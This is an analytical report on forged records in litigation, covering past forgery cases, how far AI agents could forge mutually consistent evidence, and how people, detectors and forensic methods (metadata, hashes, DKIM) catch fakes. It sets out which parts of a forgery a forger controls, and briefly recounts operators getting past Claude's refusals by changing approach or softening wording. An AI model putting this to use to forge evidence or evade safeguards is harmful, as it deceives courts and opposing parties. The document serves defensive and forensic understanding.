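Metricolor had argued that a jury should decide whether the handwritten notes were genuine. That argument would have had some force if the judge had only been deciding whether to admit the notes under Rule 901. But the judge ended the case as a punishment, which did not require leaving the question to a jury.

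### Where the three sets broke

| Case | Inside a document | Between documents | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *COPA v Wright* | Typesetting features too new for 2008 | A 2012 deed naming a company that Wright acquired in 2014 | The tax office's copies of emails; mail server logs |
| *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg* | Recent ink and suspicious typesetting, according to the defence | The StreetFax contract that Ceglia emailed in 2004 | Harvard's email server |
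| *Metricolor v. L'Oreal* | File dates years later than the dates shown | Genuine and altered versions of one email | Brenner's original file |

Each court had several kinds of fault in front of it, so it is hard to say which kind mattered most. More care could have prevented many of the faults in the first two columns. Wright could have avoided newer typesetting features, and D'Amico could have checked what else was in the PDF. But neither could have rewritten records that other people already held. Such records help expose a forgery only if they exist and the opponent can get them.

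Much of the evidence also came from the forgers' own files. Ceglia's old email and D'Amico's computer both held versions of events from before the lawsuits. Opponents usually need a court's help to search these files. Wright's side ignored COPA's requests for complete copies of his drives until Mellor ordered him to provide one, and Metricolor tried to stop the review of D'Amico's files.

### The forgeries that nobody caught

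These cases show how a forged set can fail, but not how often forged sets succeed, because a forgery that works usually looks like an ordinary win or settlement and nobody counts it as a forgery.

Studying only the forgeries that were caught can be misleading. Suppose 100 litigants forge sets of records, 20 of them leave an impossible date in a file, and opponents catch only those 20. Every known forgery would then contain an impossible date, and someone who studied the known cases might conclude that forgers always make this mistake, even though 80 of the 100 did not.

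The real cases are unrepresentative in other ways. COPA, Facebook and L'Oréal could all pay for years of litigation and forensic work. The supplier in the roofing dispute has only $48,000 at stake, so it might settle, even if it knew the records were false, rather than spend more than that on experts. The three forgers also told stories that stretched back years and involved many other people, which left far more outside records to check than a single invented private conversation would.

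A forgery may go undetected even in a full trial. Gatehouse Chambers' *Forging documents in litigation constituted an unlawful means conspiracy* (2024) describes *Takhar v Gracefield Developments*, an English case in which a woman lost her claim because of a forged document. She later had the judgment set aside and successfully sued over the forgery. If she had given up after losing, the original judgment would still stand, and the other side would appear to have won honestly.

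Mellor described most of Wright's forgeries as clumsy. He recalled Wright testifying at least twice that if he had forged a document, it would have been far more convincing. This was a poor defence given the evidence against him, but other forgers may well have done a better job, and they are the least likely to appear in a judgment.

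## How far can AI agents go in forging records that agree?

An AI agent could help a forger avoid many of the mistakes that exposed Wright, Ceglia and D'Amico, but it could not rewrite the records that other people held. A forged set has to be consistent in four ways:

- in its story: the names, dates and amounts match, so that the email, the call and the invoice all give $48,000
- in its form: each record looks or sounds like its supposed source, down to the supplier's letterhead and the manager's voice
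- in its technical traces: the data stored in and around each file fits the claimed dates and devices
- with outside records: nothing in the set conflicts with what other people hold, such as the phone company's log

Better AI can improve the first three because the forger controls the files behind them, but the fourth depends on files the forger usually cannot alter.

### Keeping the story straight

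Research done for harmless purposes shows that software can keep far more records consistent than the six the roofing contractor needs. Developers need company files to test AI systems for office work, but real files contain private information, so some researchers generate the files of invented companies. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) generated 4,788 records covering 60 days at an imaginary firm with 41 employees, including 3,158 chat threads, 552 emails, 193 meeting transcripts and eight invoices, all tied to the same events. Customers wrote only when an event gave them a reason to, so even the gaps in the records fitted the story. *GroundEval* (2026) uses a similar invented firm, with 72 people, nine office systems and 22,530 logged events.

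Language models did worse on their own. Flynt had a model write sets of five documents about each of ten incidents, and measured how closely the documents agreed on people, equipment and ticket numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.85 at best, while Flynt's full system scored 0.99. The gap is only a rough guide, because Flynt compared the system's records with a master list of facts, but compared the model's documents with one another.

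Flynt also noticed that when the model invented a detail in an early document, later documents tended to repeat it. The documents then agreed with each other but not with the facts the model had received. That ruins a test dataset, but it would be a much smaller problem for a forger, whose story is false anyway. It would matter only if someone else had a record of the true detail.

Agents also make errors on long tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a Microsoft Research study of 19 models, even the strongest models corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content by the end of a long series of edits. One wrong amount could expose a set of forged records. But those models date from early 2026, and developers have since released better ones. A contractor with six short records could also proofread them.

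### Looking and sounding right

Plenty of evidence shows that AI can forge single documents. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) contains 4,061 receipts and forms in nine languages that researchers forged with AI for testing detection software. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,235 receipts, some real and some made by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Both projects have authors from the fraud-detection industry, which gains if people worry about forgery.

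Criminals and propagandists make such documents too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share purchase confirmations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who forged government documents, including messages from the defence ministry. Another user, linked to Iran, had Anthropic's model Claude imitate the styles of three Iranian writers. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that several accounts used OpenAI's models to pose as law firms and impersonate real attorneys.

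These cases show that people use AI for this purpose, but not that the results would survive an expert's examination. Some evidence suggests that forged identity papers would not. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested several publicly available image generators and found that they could copy the general look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic features. It concluded that the risk of forgeries good enough to pass forensic checks may be overestimated. ICAEW (2025), a British accountants' body, quoted a sceptic who said they had yet to see an AI-made receipt that would fool them.

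Vinogradov's result is less reassuring about business records because governments design passports to be hard to copy, while an invoice is a page of text with a logo and an email may have no design. The recording of the manager is the hardest of the six records to forge, but the fakes used in the 2019 phone fraud and the 2024 Hong Kong videoconference had already fooled people who knew the real speakers or worked for them.

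### Technical traces

Hidden data helped expose the email that Wright forged during his trial. A forger can change much of the data stored in a file, and Anthropic found that some propagandists removed metadata from their material before delivering it. Removing metadata is easier than making it consistent. But while a recording with no creation date doesn't contradict the contractor's account, it doesn't support it either, and an examiner may ask why the date is missing.

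Shared details can also reveal that several files came from one source. Anthropic traced about 70 news websites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write their articles. The sites looked like separate local newsrooms, but their shared hosting led back to a single account. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic could also see what the agency was asking Claude to do, an advantage the roofing supplier would not have.

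None of this tests whether an agent could give an email, a recording and a signed PDF technical histories that fit together well enough to satisfy an examiner. An agent may well know more about file formats than D'Amico did and could probably spot an obvious anachronism, but the claim that it could forge such a consistent set of records is an inference.

### Why outside records are different

A forger can fabricate a bank statement but cannot change the bank's own ledger. If the contractor invents a payment, an agent can produce a statement that shows it, and could in principle produce an entire ledger to match. *SynthCorp* (2026), another project that creates test data, generates company databases with up to 1,000 tables and keeps them consistent with the company's written policies. The bank's real ledger would still not show the payment, and a more detailed forgery would give the supplier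 more entries to compare with it.

Greater skill at writing records does not solve this problem, because the contractor lacks access. Someone could break into the bank and change the ledger, but that is a different and riskier crime, and the bank may have backups and access logs. Anthropic describes many break-ins in which AI did much of the work, but the intruders mostly wanted to copy data and sell it or demand a ransom, and copying data does not change the original.

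This protection fails when there is no outside record to check. One may never have existed, as with a promise made over lunch, or the phone company may have deleted its log by the time anyone asks. A fraudster who planned ahead could also have made a real call on 4 March to get it into the log. The contractor who starts forging only after the panels leak is too late to do that.

A forger might also fake the outside source. Anthropic found that a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write stories that then appeared on several outlets, so that a claim seemed independently confirmed. The equivalent in court would be a forged letter from the phone company. It might fool a judge who accepted it from the contractor, but not one who received the log directly from the company.

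### Have agents made linked sets?

AI forgery of single documents is well established. The most direct evidence about linked sets of documents comes from *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The study used 47 genuine financial documents belonging to one consenting person, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms from 12 banks, employers and other institutions. AI agents replaced that person's identity with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 forged PDFs in three packages.

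The packages looked right, and the agents kept the original fonts and layouts, but the records in them did not always agree. Of the 132 files that reviewers assessed, 101 contained an account number or taxpayer number that conflicted with another number in the same file or elsewhere in the package. Some pay stubs also still had the real owner's name in their bookmarks. The researchers knew about the conflicting numbers and left them in, so the result is not the best that agents could do. Even so, three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know the files had been altered, pointed to a real sign of forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgements.

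The agents had an easier job than the roofing contractor's agents would have. They left every amount, date and balance unchanged, so the financial details were consistent because they were true of a real person. They did not have to invent an agreement and keep its details consistent across an email, a phone call and an invoice. The study also comes from Scam.ai, which has an interest in the subject because it sells document-fraud detection.

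Flynt's invented firm has a fictional story told consistently across many kinds of record, which Ren and colleagues' packages lack. But Flynt was not trying to pass the records off as a real company's, and nobody tested whether they would convince a hostile lawyer. It is reasonable to infer from the two projects together that an agent could produce the contractor's six records with a consistent story and a convincing appearance, though neither project demonstrates this.

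The misuse reports also do not establish how far agents can go in forging records that agree. The scammers OpenAI describes used fake profiles, fake trading screens and forged share confirmations. These could easily support one another, but OpenAI does not say that an agent assembled a matching set for any particular victim. Anthropic describes dossiers fabricated against a Malaysian opposition politician and civil-society groups, but these were meant for political use, where no opponent has a right to demand the original files.

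A limited search of news coverage in December 2026 for AI-faked emails and invoices found no court case in which an agent had made a linked set of exhibits. Novinky.cz's *Soudní procesy v ohrožení?* reports that undisclosed or improper use of AI, a much wider category, had affected at least 25 cases in England and Wales during the year. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that a lawyer's filing included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, which was a false account of the evidence rather than a forged exhibit.

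One news search could easily miss a case, and even a thorough search would miss forgeries that went undetected. Courts are also slow to rule. If a case took as long as COPA's against Wright, a set of records forged in the summer of 2026 might not appear in a judgment until 2029.

### What changes when forgery is cheap

People could already forge six matching records, so the main argument that AI makes a difference is that it reduces the work involved. As the odds in the roofing example showed, agreement between records is weaker evidence when it takes little work to fake. An honest contractor's six genuine records would therefore count for less too.

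Expense claims suggest what people do when forgery takes almost no effort. The figures come from AppZen, which sells software for checking such claims. AI-made receipts rose from 0 percent of the fake documents it flagged in March 2025 to 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. ICAEW cited an AppZen figure of about 14 percent for September 2025. The latest figure was based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees, worth $148,143 in total. That is about $100 each, an amount for which few people would spend a day forging a receipt.

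These numbers describe the AI-generated share of the fakes that one vendor caught, so they don't show that fraud has grown. The share could have risen partly because the vendor's software got better at recognising AI. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes an AppZen co-founder saying that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. It also notes that earlier fakes used templates, which were presumably cheap as well, so many of these employees may have cheated before and changed their method.

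Anthropic makes a similar argument about hacking: AI has lowered the cost of an attack, so less valuable targets have become worth attacking. The same could happen in litigation. Wright wanted recognition as the inventor of Bitcoin and Ceglia wanted half of Facebook, and either prize could justify months of work. Few people would spend months forging records for $48,000, but more might try if AI cut the work to an afternoon.

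The supplier's work might not get easier at the same rate. The supplier would still have to obtain the phone log, perhaps with a court's help, and might have to pay an expert to examine the recording. AI could help it compare documents, but only after it had obtained something to compare them with.

AI makes written conversations cheap to fake, but passing a live check can still require human labour. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the studio still paid real people to appear on live video calls, because users wanted proof that the profiles were genuine.

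### Is the threat overstated?

People have always forged sets of records. Sceptics can argue that courts have coped, but that is hard to judge from the forgeries that opponents caught. AI may change little if people with small claims have been forging records all along, but it may change a great deal if the work involved put most of them off.

A better objection is that every extra record creates more chances of a contradiction. Six records can be paired in 15 ways, and each one can also conflict with something outside the set. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each pair has a 2 percent chance of containing a contradiction and that each record has a 10 percent chance of conflicting with an outside record. Suppose also that an agent cuts the first figure to 0.2 percent but cannot change the second. If these chances are independent, and the supplier notices every contradiction in the records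 it has, the forger's risk of exposure is as follows:

| What the supplier can check | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the six records | 26% | 3% |
| The six records and all relevant outside records | 61% | 48% |

The objection holds up well in the second row. A contractor who forged only the email would run a 10 percent risk of conflict with an outside record, so forging the other five records as well makes exposure much more likely, even with a very careful agent. The objection fails in the first row, where the agent removes most of the risk. A supplier that cannot afford to look beyond the contractor's exhibits would therefore lose the most. The percentages are invented, but other figures would produce the same pattern as long as the agent reduced contradictions within the set and did not alter outside records.

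Sceptics also note that commercial AI services refuse some requests and keep logs. Refusals stop only some misuse. Claude declined to name real people as militants for the operator in the Central African Republic. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the hacker changed approach. The Malaysian operation got round some refusals by negotiating milder wording.

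Forged business records are especially hard for a refusal system to catch because honest people ask for the same documents. A request for a $48,000 invoice looks the same whether or not anybody owes the money. Anthropic had this problem with a Russian buyer who was evading trade controls. The buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request seemed ordinary on its own.

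Logs could be more useful than refusals. If the contractor had used a commercial service to write the manager's emails, the AI company might have a dated record that the contractor could not alter, making the company an independent source. The supplier would have to know which service to ask, and the company would need to have kept the record and be willing or legally obliged to hand it over. If the contractor had used a model on a private computer, there might be no such record. Anthropic describes a surveillance system in Mali that ran on local models and kept working after Anthropic banned the developer's account.

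AI companies can also notice large operations more easily than small ones. Anthropic found a network of 70 websites and a Bangladeshi propagandist who used 29 accounts. A contractor who forged six records once, among many ordinary invoices, would give the company little reason to investigate.

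## Can people or detection software tell real evidence from fake?

People do little better than guessing at telling good AI fakes from genuine items, and in some tests they do worse. Detection software can do well on fakes from a familiar generator, but it often misses fakes from a new one. A court could not safely rely on either to decide whether the roofing contractor's recording is real.

### Judges and lawyers as detectors

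American evidence law relies on judges and jurors to recognise fakes, so three researchers at Florida State University tested whether people can. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports their main results. The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated.

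Overall, participants did slightly worse than chance, and the difference was statistically significant. They performed at chance for images and audio and below it for video and text. Legal training gave no advantage. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately.

Participants were also too quick to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. A jury with the same habits might believe a forged recording of the sales manager but reject real emails. Rejecting real emails would help a supplier who falsely claimed that an honest contractor's emails were fake.

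A score below chance is odd, because someone with no ability should get about half the answers right. If half the items are real, a lower score means people called the real ones fake more often than they called the fake ones fake. The choice of items may explain some of this. The 28 items covered four media, an average of only seven each, so a few strange-looking genuine videos could have pulled the score down. With 1,783 participants, the result is precise for those 28 items, but it does not show how people would judge video or text in general.

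*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found that they could not reliably distinguish news written by six language models from news written by humans. An earlier article, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, put people's chance of detecting synthetic media online at about 50%.

Even perfect detection of AI writing would not show whether the contractor's emails are forged, because a forger can write fake emails without AI, and the manager could have used a chatbot to word a real offer.

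### Photographs from everyday disputes

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested the kind of photograph that people submit in small civil claims. The researchers collected 200 real photos from public sources, 20 in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts, and left out polished studio shots. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each photo, and six image generators each made a picture from every description. The resulting set, SLED-1400, contains the 200 originals and all 1,200 fakes, whether or not they were convincing.

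In one study, 136 volunteers recruited online, not selected for forensic expertise, each viewed ten real and ten fake images. They could answer "unsure" but could not zoom in. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8 percent of the time. They judged 35.8 percent of the real photos to be fake and 34.6 percent of the fakes to be real.

The volunteers' success depended heavily on which model generated the image. They caught 93 percent of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 percent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They still had some ability to pick out the Gemini images, though far too little to settle a lawsuit, because they called only 35.8 percent of the real photos fake. People who saw no difference would have called both kinds fake equally often. Tan and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic when they describe the 48.5 percent figure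 as indistinguishable from chance.

The volunteers caught about 71 percent of the fake receipts but also rejected 51.3 percent of the real ones. When they explained these mistakes, they pointed to creases, warped edges and uneven text, which are normal on crumpled till receipts. Telling jurors to look harder for flaws could therefore make them more likely to reject an honest party's real evidence.

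More time did not help much either. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72 percent of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6 percent, probably because people spent longest on the hardest images. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the Florida State study, and the most confident answers were right 82 percent of the time. That may be because two of the six generators made fakes that people could easily and confidently spot.

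### AI models as judges

Tan and colleagues also showed all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. They also ran three detectors, programs built specifically to recognise AI images. The table gives the share of images in each group that people and software judged correctly.

| Images | People | Average of four AI models | Best of three dedicated detectors |
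|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64.2% | 100% | At least 97.5% |
| Fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Fakes from Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Fakes from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| Fakes from GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Fakes from Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |

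The four AI models never classified a real photo as fake, so in this test a "fake" result was strong evidence, but a "real" result meant little. The perfect score on real photos may overstate the models' accuracy, because those photos came from public collections and some could have been in the training data. The contractor's own photos of leaking panels would not have been.

The models could also have caught more fakes with a lower threshold for calling an image fake, though they would have wrongly flagged some real photos. Tan and colleagues used each model's verdicts and stated confidence to rank the images by how suspicious they were. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real photo 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people. The models and generators in the study date from around the end of 2025, and developers have since released better ones, so the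 exact percentages are already out of date.

People sometimes noticed clues that the models missed. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A volunteer rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models classified it as real with high confidence.

Asking several models instead of one helped less because the models often missed the same fakes. All four missed the same 38.8 percent, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have missed only about 10 percent. As with the contractor's six records, agreement was weaker evidence because the sources were not independent. Human errors overlapped less with the models' errors, so a mixed panel of people and models would do better, though people and models were both wrong on 15.2 percent of the images.

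### Detectors on unfamiliar images

The dedicated detectors did worst. One of them, UnivFD, caught none of the 1,200 fakes. But these detectors are based on research published between 2020 and 2023, and the generators are much newer. The results show how badly a detector can do on unfamiliar material, but they are weaker evidence about the best detectors now on sale.

Ali (2026), a researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested detection models in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. The test used 2,000 images that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in the week after its release and, for comparison, 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014.

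Three open-source detectors, all trained before GPT-Image-2 came out, gave very different results. The first caught 85 percent of the AI images but wrongly flagged 16.8 percent of the real photos. The second caught 79.1 percent and wrongly flagged 5.5 percent. The third wrongly flagged only one real photo in 2,000 but caught just 7.5 percent of the AI images. Its scores separated AI images from real photos fairly well, but its cut-off for calling an image fake was much too high for these images. A lawyer who saw only its real-or-fake labels could not have known this.

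A commercial detector from Hive did best. On a subset of 400 images, it caught 84 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged none of the real ones. It identified GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 images it caught, which suggests that Hive had already trained it on images from that generator. It might miss more images from generators it wasn't trained on.

Developers' own accuracy figures can be too high. Ali writes that the developers of the open-source detector Community Forensics reported 89.2 percent accuracy, but a later independent test found about 75 percent.

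Evidence often reaches a lawyer as a screenshot, a file that a chat app has compressed, or a recording of a recording. Ali's AI images had at least passed through a social network, but neither Ali nor Tan and colleagues deliberately compressed or re-recorded anything. Both studies also used only still images, so they can't show whether software would catch a fake voice in the call of 4 March.

### Requiring several detectors to agree

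Ali proposes combining detectors through abductive reasoning, that is, looking for the explanation that best fits all the results. If several detectors that work differently all flag an image, the most likely explanation is that AI made it. In practice, the method Ali tested was to count the detectors that flagged an image and act only if enough did.

Ali ran this test with the three open-source detectors on all 4,000 images. On the 400-image subset, Ali added Hive's detector and a check for SynthID, a hidden watermark that OpenAI puts in its images.

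| Number that must flag the image | Three detectors: AI images caught | Three detectors: real photos flagged | Five checks: AI images caught | Five checks: real photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95.7% | 20.7% | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| At least two | 69.5% | 1.7% | 91.5% | 2.0% |
| At least three | 6.5% | 0% | 69.0% | 0% |

Requiring a second detector to agree removed most of the false alarms and kept most of the correct detections, because the detectors had different strengths. Their mistakes were not fully independent, however. If they had been, about 19 of the 2,000 real photos would have been wrongly flagged as fake by two of the three open-source detectors, based on each detector's error rate. The actual number was 33.

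Requiring two of the five checks to agree caught 183 of the 200 AI images, 15 more than Hive's detector alone, but it also wrongly flagged four real photos, while Hive's detector flagged none. Ali combined detectors on the grounds that a false accusation can do more harm in court than a missed fake. By that reasoning, Hive's detector alone might have been the better choice for these images.

Ali acknowledges that a single detector with a stricter cut-off would also raise fewer false alarms, but did not compare the two approaches. Another weakness is that the real photos were all at least twelve years old, so the detectors may partly have been separating old photos from new images. Ali recommends repeating the test with newer photos, and warns that a detector with no false alarms in 200 photos could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.8 percent.

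The watermark check found SynthID in only 36 of the 200 AI images and in none of the real photos. The earliest watermarked image dated from 25 April 2026, four days after the generator's release. Even among the 55 AI images posted from that day on, 19 had no detectable watermark, so the lack of one is weak evidence that an image is real.

### What the federal rules committee heard

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules opened its 15 October 2026 meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Anderson also said that each company uses its own watermarking system, so nobody has a universal way to check. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, told the committee that people cannot distinguish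 the output of recent models from authentic media, and that this output takes little time or money to produce. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) also covered the two companies' warnings.

Norder's claim is close to what the experiments found, although the volunteers in Tan and colleagues' study still had a slight ability to spot even the best fakes. Anderson's claim goes further than the evidence. Hive's detector caught most of the images Ali collected from one of OpenAI's generators, but this success depended on the generator being familiar, and a forger can choose another one. Anderson's prediction would hold if generators always stayed ahead of detectors. That is possible, but no experiment on today's software can establish it. Both speakers have also worked on labelling AI content at its source, which becomes more important if detection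 fails.

The panel's three technical experts were Hany Farid of Dartmouth, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern, and James Horan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Brinsa, press coverage focused on the industry warning. A search in December 2026 found no published account of what the three experts told the committee, but Farid and Subrahmanian have discussed the subject elsewhere.

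Bassett's *Dartmouth’s Hany Farid Confronts the Rise of AI-Generated Fakes* (2026) calls Farid a pioneer of digital forensics. In June, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that he had become less confident in his abilities. In July, Farid said that deepfakes were evading detection tools he had built, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). *Deepfakes in Court* (2025), co-written by Subrahmanian, calls detection technologies unreliable and biased and says that no current method can tell AI output from authentic material with certainty.

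Both experts share the companies' doubts about current tools. *Deepfakes in Court* is more cautious than Anderson about the future because it describes current detection and does not rule out a better method. GovTech reports that Farid has also suggested a way to avoid judging images by appearance. AI companies could store a hash or similar fingerprint of every image they generate, and a court could ask them whether a disputed image was theirs. This idea has the same limits as relying on AI companies' logs.

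### One item at a time

The experiments all tested single items without the history that a court would normally have. Tan and colleagues point out that their volunteers saw no case files, testimony or supporting exhibits, and did not know who had handled an image. The volunteers also knew that some of the images were fake, which probably made them more suspicious than a juror would be of an exhibit that nobody had challenged.

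When a detector tests each record in a set separately, an honest party's chance of being wrongly flagged rises with the number of records. Suppose a detector wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of genuine records, as one of Ali's did with photographs, and that its errors were independent. An honest contractor with six genuine records would have a 29 percent chance of having at least one flagged.

Seeing the whole set could make people better or worse at spotting a forgery. The phone company's log might expose a fake recording that sounds perfect, but a juror who would have doubted the recording alone might believe it because five other records match it. Researchers could measure these effects by giving some people only the recording and others all six records, with half of the sets forged, and then showing the phone log to some members of each group.

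## What can a file's own data and history prove?

People and detectors assess a recording mainly by how it looks or sounds. A forensic examiner can also work out which device or program made the file and what has happened to it since. These findings can expose a forgery that sounds perfect, or support an honest party whose recording sounds odd. However, they only establish the file's history, and an unaltered file can still record something false.

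### Getting the original file

Metadata is the data stored with a file about its making and handling, such as times, device and software. Ball (2026), in *Detecting Deep Fakes*, describes it as a chain of custody embedded in the file itself. (Craig Ball is a Texas trial lawyer and computer forensic examiner whose guide for lawyers, *Forensic Tells*, appeared in February 2026.)

According to eDiscovery Today's *A Practitioner's Guide to Detecting Deep Fakes and Authenticating Digital Evidence* (2026), Ball's guide warns that lawyers too often rely on screenshots, printed photos and compressed clips, which have lost important metadata. They should ask for the native file (the file in its original format) and any records showing how it was sent by email or through a cloud service. If the parties genuinely dispute the file and enough is at stake, they should also ask for the device that made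 it or a complete copy of its storage.

In the roofing dispute, the supplier would ask for the audio file of the 4 March call and the phone that recorded it. The phone might hold other recordings from that week, earlier versions of the file, or no trace of the recording. The absence of any trace would be suspicious, but the contractor might have changed phones. Ball also recommends using written questions and depositions to commit the other side to an account of how the evidence came about. A contractor who has sworn that the phone recorded the call directly will find it harder to say later that the file went through an editing program.

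The two sides in a case may not have the same file. Forensic Magazine's *A Real Evidence Lead or a Deepfake Fraud?* describes a video that a prosecutor received by AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices. The defence lawyer had no Apple device, so the prosecutor texted the video instead. Nobody saved the original, and the two sides didn't realise they were working from different files until deliberations.

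### Copying and hashing

Even opening a file can alter its metadata, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Deepfakes, falsified evidence and family law*, so an examiner works on a copy. Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real* describes the usual routine. The examiner blocks the computer from writing to the drive, computes the file's hash, makes a copy and hashes that too. If the two hashes match, the original goes into a secure archive and the examiner works on the copy.

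Deleting a single pixel produces an entirely different hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. A match shows only that the file has not changed since someone first hashed it, so an early hash is more useful than a late one. If an outside backup service had hashed the recording on 4 March, a match would show that the file already existed that day.

A hash mismatch is easy to misread. It does not show how much has changed, so a corrected title and a replaced sentence look equally drastic. Messaging apps often compress what they send, which changes the hash but not the conversation. A match can also mislead, because a file's hash normally covers its contents but not the dates that the computer stores separately. Someone could therefore alter those dates without changing the hash.

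### Reading the metadata

A photograph's embedded metadata usually includes the device, the camera settings and the time, and sometimes the location. A PDF may contain the name of the program that made it and the dates it was created and last changed. The examiner compares these details with what the party says about the file. If the agreement of 6 March came from a program version released in May, the contractor would have to explain the discrepancy. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 California case, faulty metadata helped to expose a fake video.

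A wrong date often has an innocent explanation. Counsel's *Can't believe your eyes* describes a video whose metadata contained two creation times. Researchers concluded that one was when the video was recorded and the other was when someone saved the file to a computer. A June creation date on the agreement could likewise mean that the contractor downloaded it again in June. Device clocks can also be wrong.

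Missing metadata is even weaker evidence. According to Ball's guide, AI-generated images often lack the coherent metadata of a camera photo, but texting, social media and screenshots can also strip it from real photos. An honest contractor who received a photo through a chat app could therefore have a file with no more metadata than a forged one.

Consistent metadata is weak evidence that a file is authentic, because a careful forger can edit it. A date that contradicts the file's claimed history and has no innocent explanation is therefore stronger evidence of forgery than a plausible date is of authenticity.

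### File structure and comparison files

Programs also differ in how they arrange and compress the data inside a file. Forgers may overlook these differences because no one can see or hear them. *Proving what's real in a synthetic world*, from the forensic software vendor Magnet Forensics, reports that AI-generated and heavily processed images often contain signs that they were last processed with FFmpeg, a free program for converting media. Such signs establish that an image did not come straight from a camera, but not why, since many harmless apps use FFmpeg to trim or convert files. A file's structure can also help an honest party, because it may fit an original from a particular family of devices.

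An examiner can test that fit by making new recordings on the contractor's phone with the same app and comparing them with the disputed one. A close match supports the contractor's account. A difference might mean that another program made the file, or only that the app has been updated since March. Undisputed recordings from the same month would help distinguish between these explanations.

Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics* sets out a similar procedure for images, based on a guide by the software company Amped. The examiner checks metadata, compression, geometry and individual pixels, and asks whether several findings support the same interpretation. Relying on this agreement is sensible as long as the findings have separate causes. Sending a recording through a chat app once could remove its metadata, compress it, rearrange its structure and change its hash. An examiner who counted these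 as four signs of tampering would make the same mistake as the juror who multiplied the odds for all six of the contractor's records.

None of these steps would catch a phone recording of a fake voice played through a loudspeaker. The phone would have made the file, so the metadata and structure would be genuine, and the examiner would have to look for clues in the sound.

### Email headers and DKIM

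An email usually passes through several mail servers, and each one that passes it on adds a line to the message's header, a block of technical data that most email programs hide. The line includes a time and usually the names of the servers involved. An examiner can check whether the route makes sense and whether the times run in order. Small discrepancies may come from badly set clocks, and a long gap may only mean that a server was busy.

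A header in a file that the contractor supplies is still only text, which the contractor could have typed. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is much harder to fake. It works as follows:

1. The sending domain's mail system computes a hash of the message body and combines it with selected header lines, which must include the sender's address.
2. It signs the result with a private key and adds the signature to the header.
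3. The domain publishes a matching public key in the internet's directory of domain names.
4. Anyone who has the original message can use the public key to check that the signed parts have not changed.

If the manager had offered $4,800 and the contractor added a zero, the signature check would fail, and the contractor could not sign the altered message without the supplier's private key. A valid signature from the supplier's domain would therefore be strong evidence that the supplier's mail system sent the 3 March offer in exactly those words, although someone else might have used the manager's account.

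The signature's value depends on who holds the key. The contractor could sign a new email with an old date if they run the mail server for their own domain, but not without help if a large provider holds the key. The examiner also has to check which domain signed the message, since a signature from an unrelated domain does not connect the message to the supplier.

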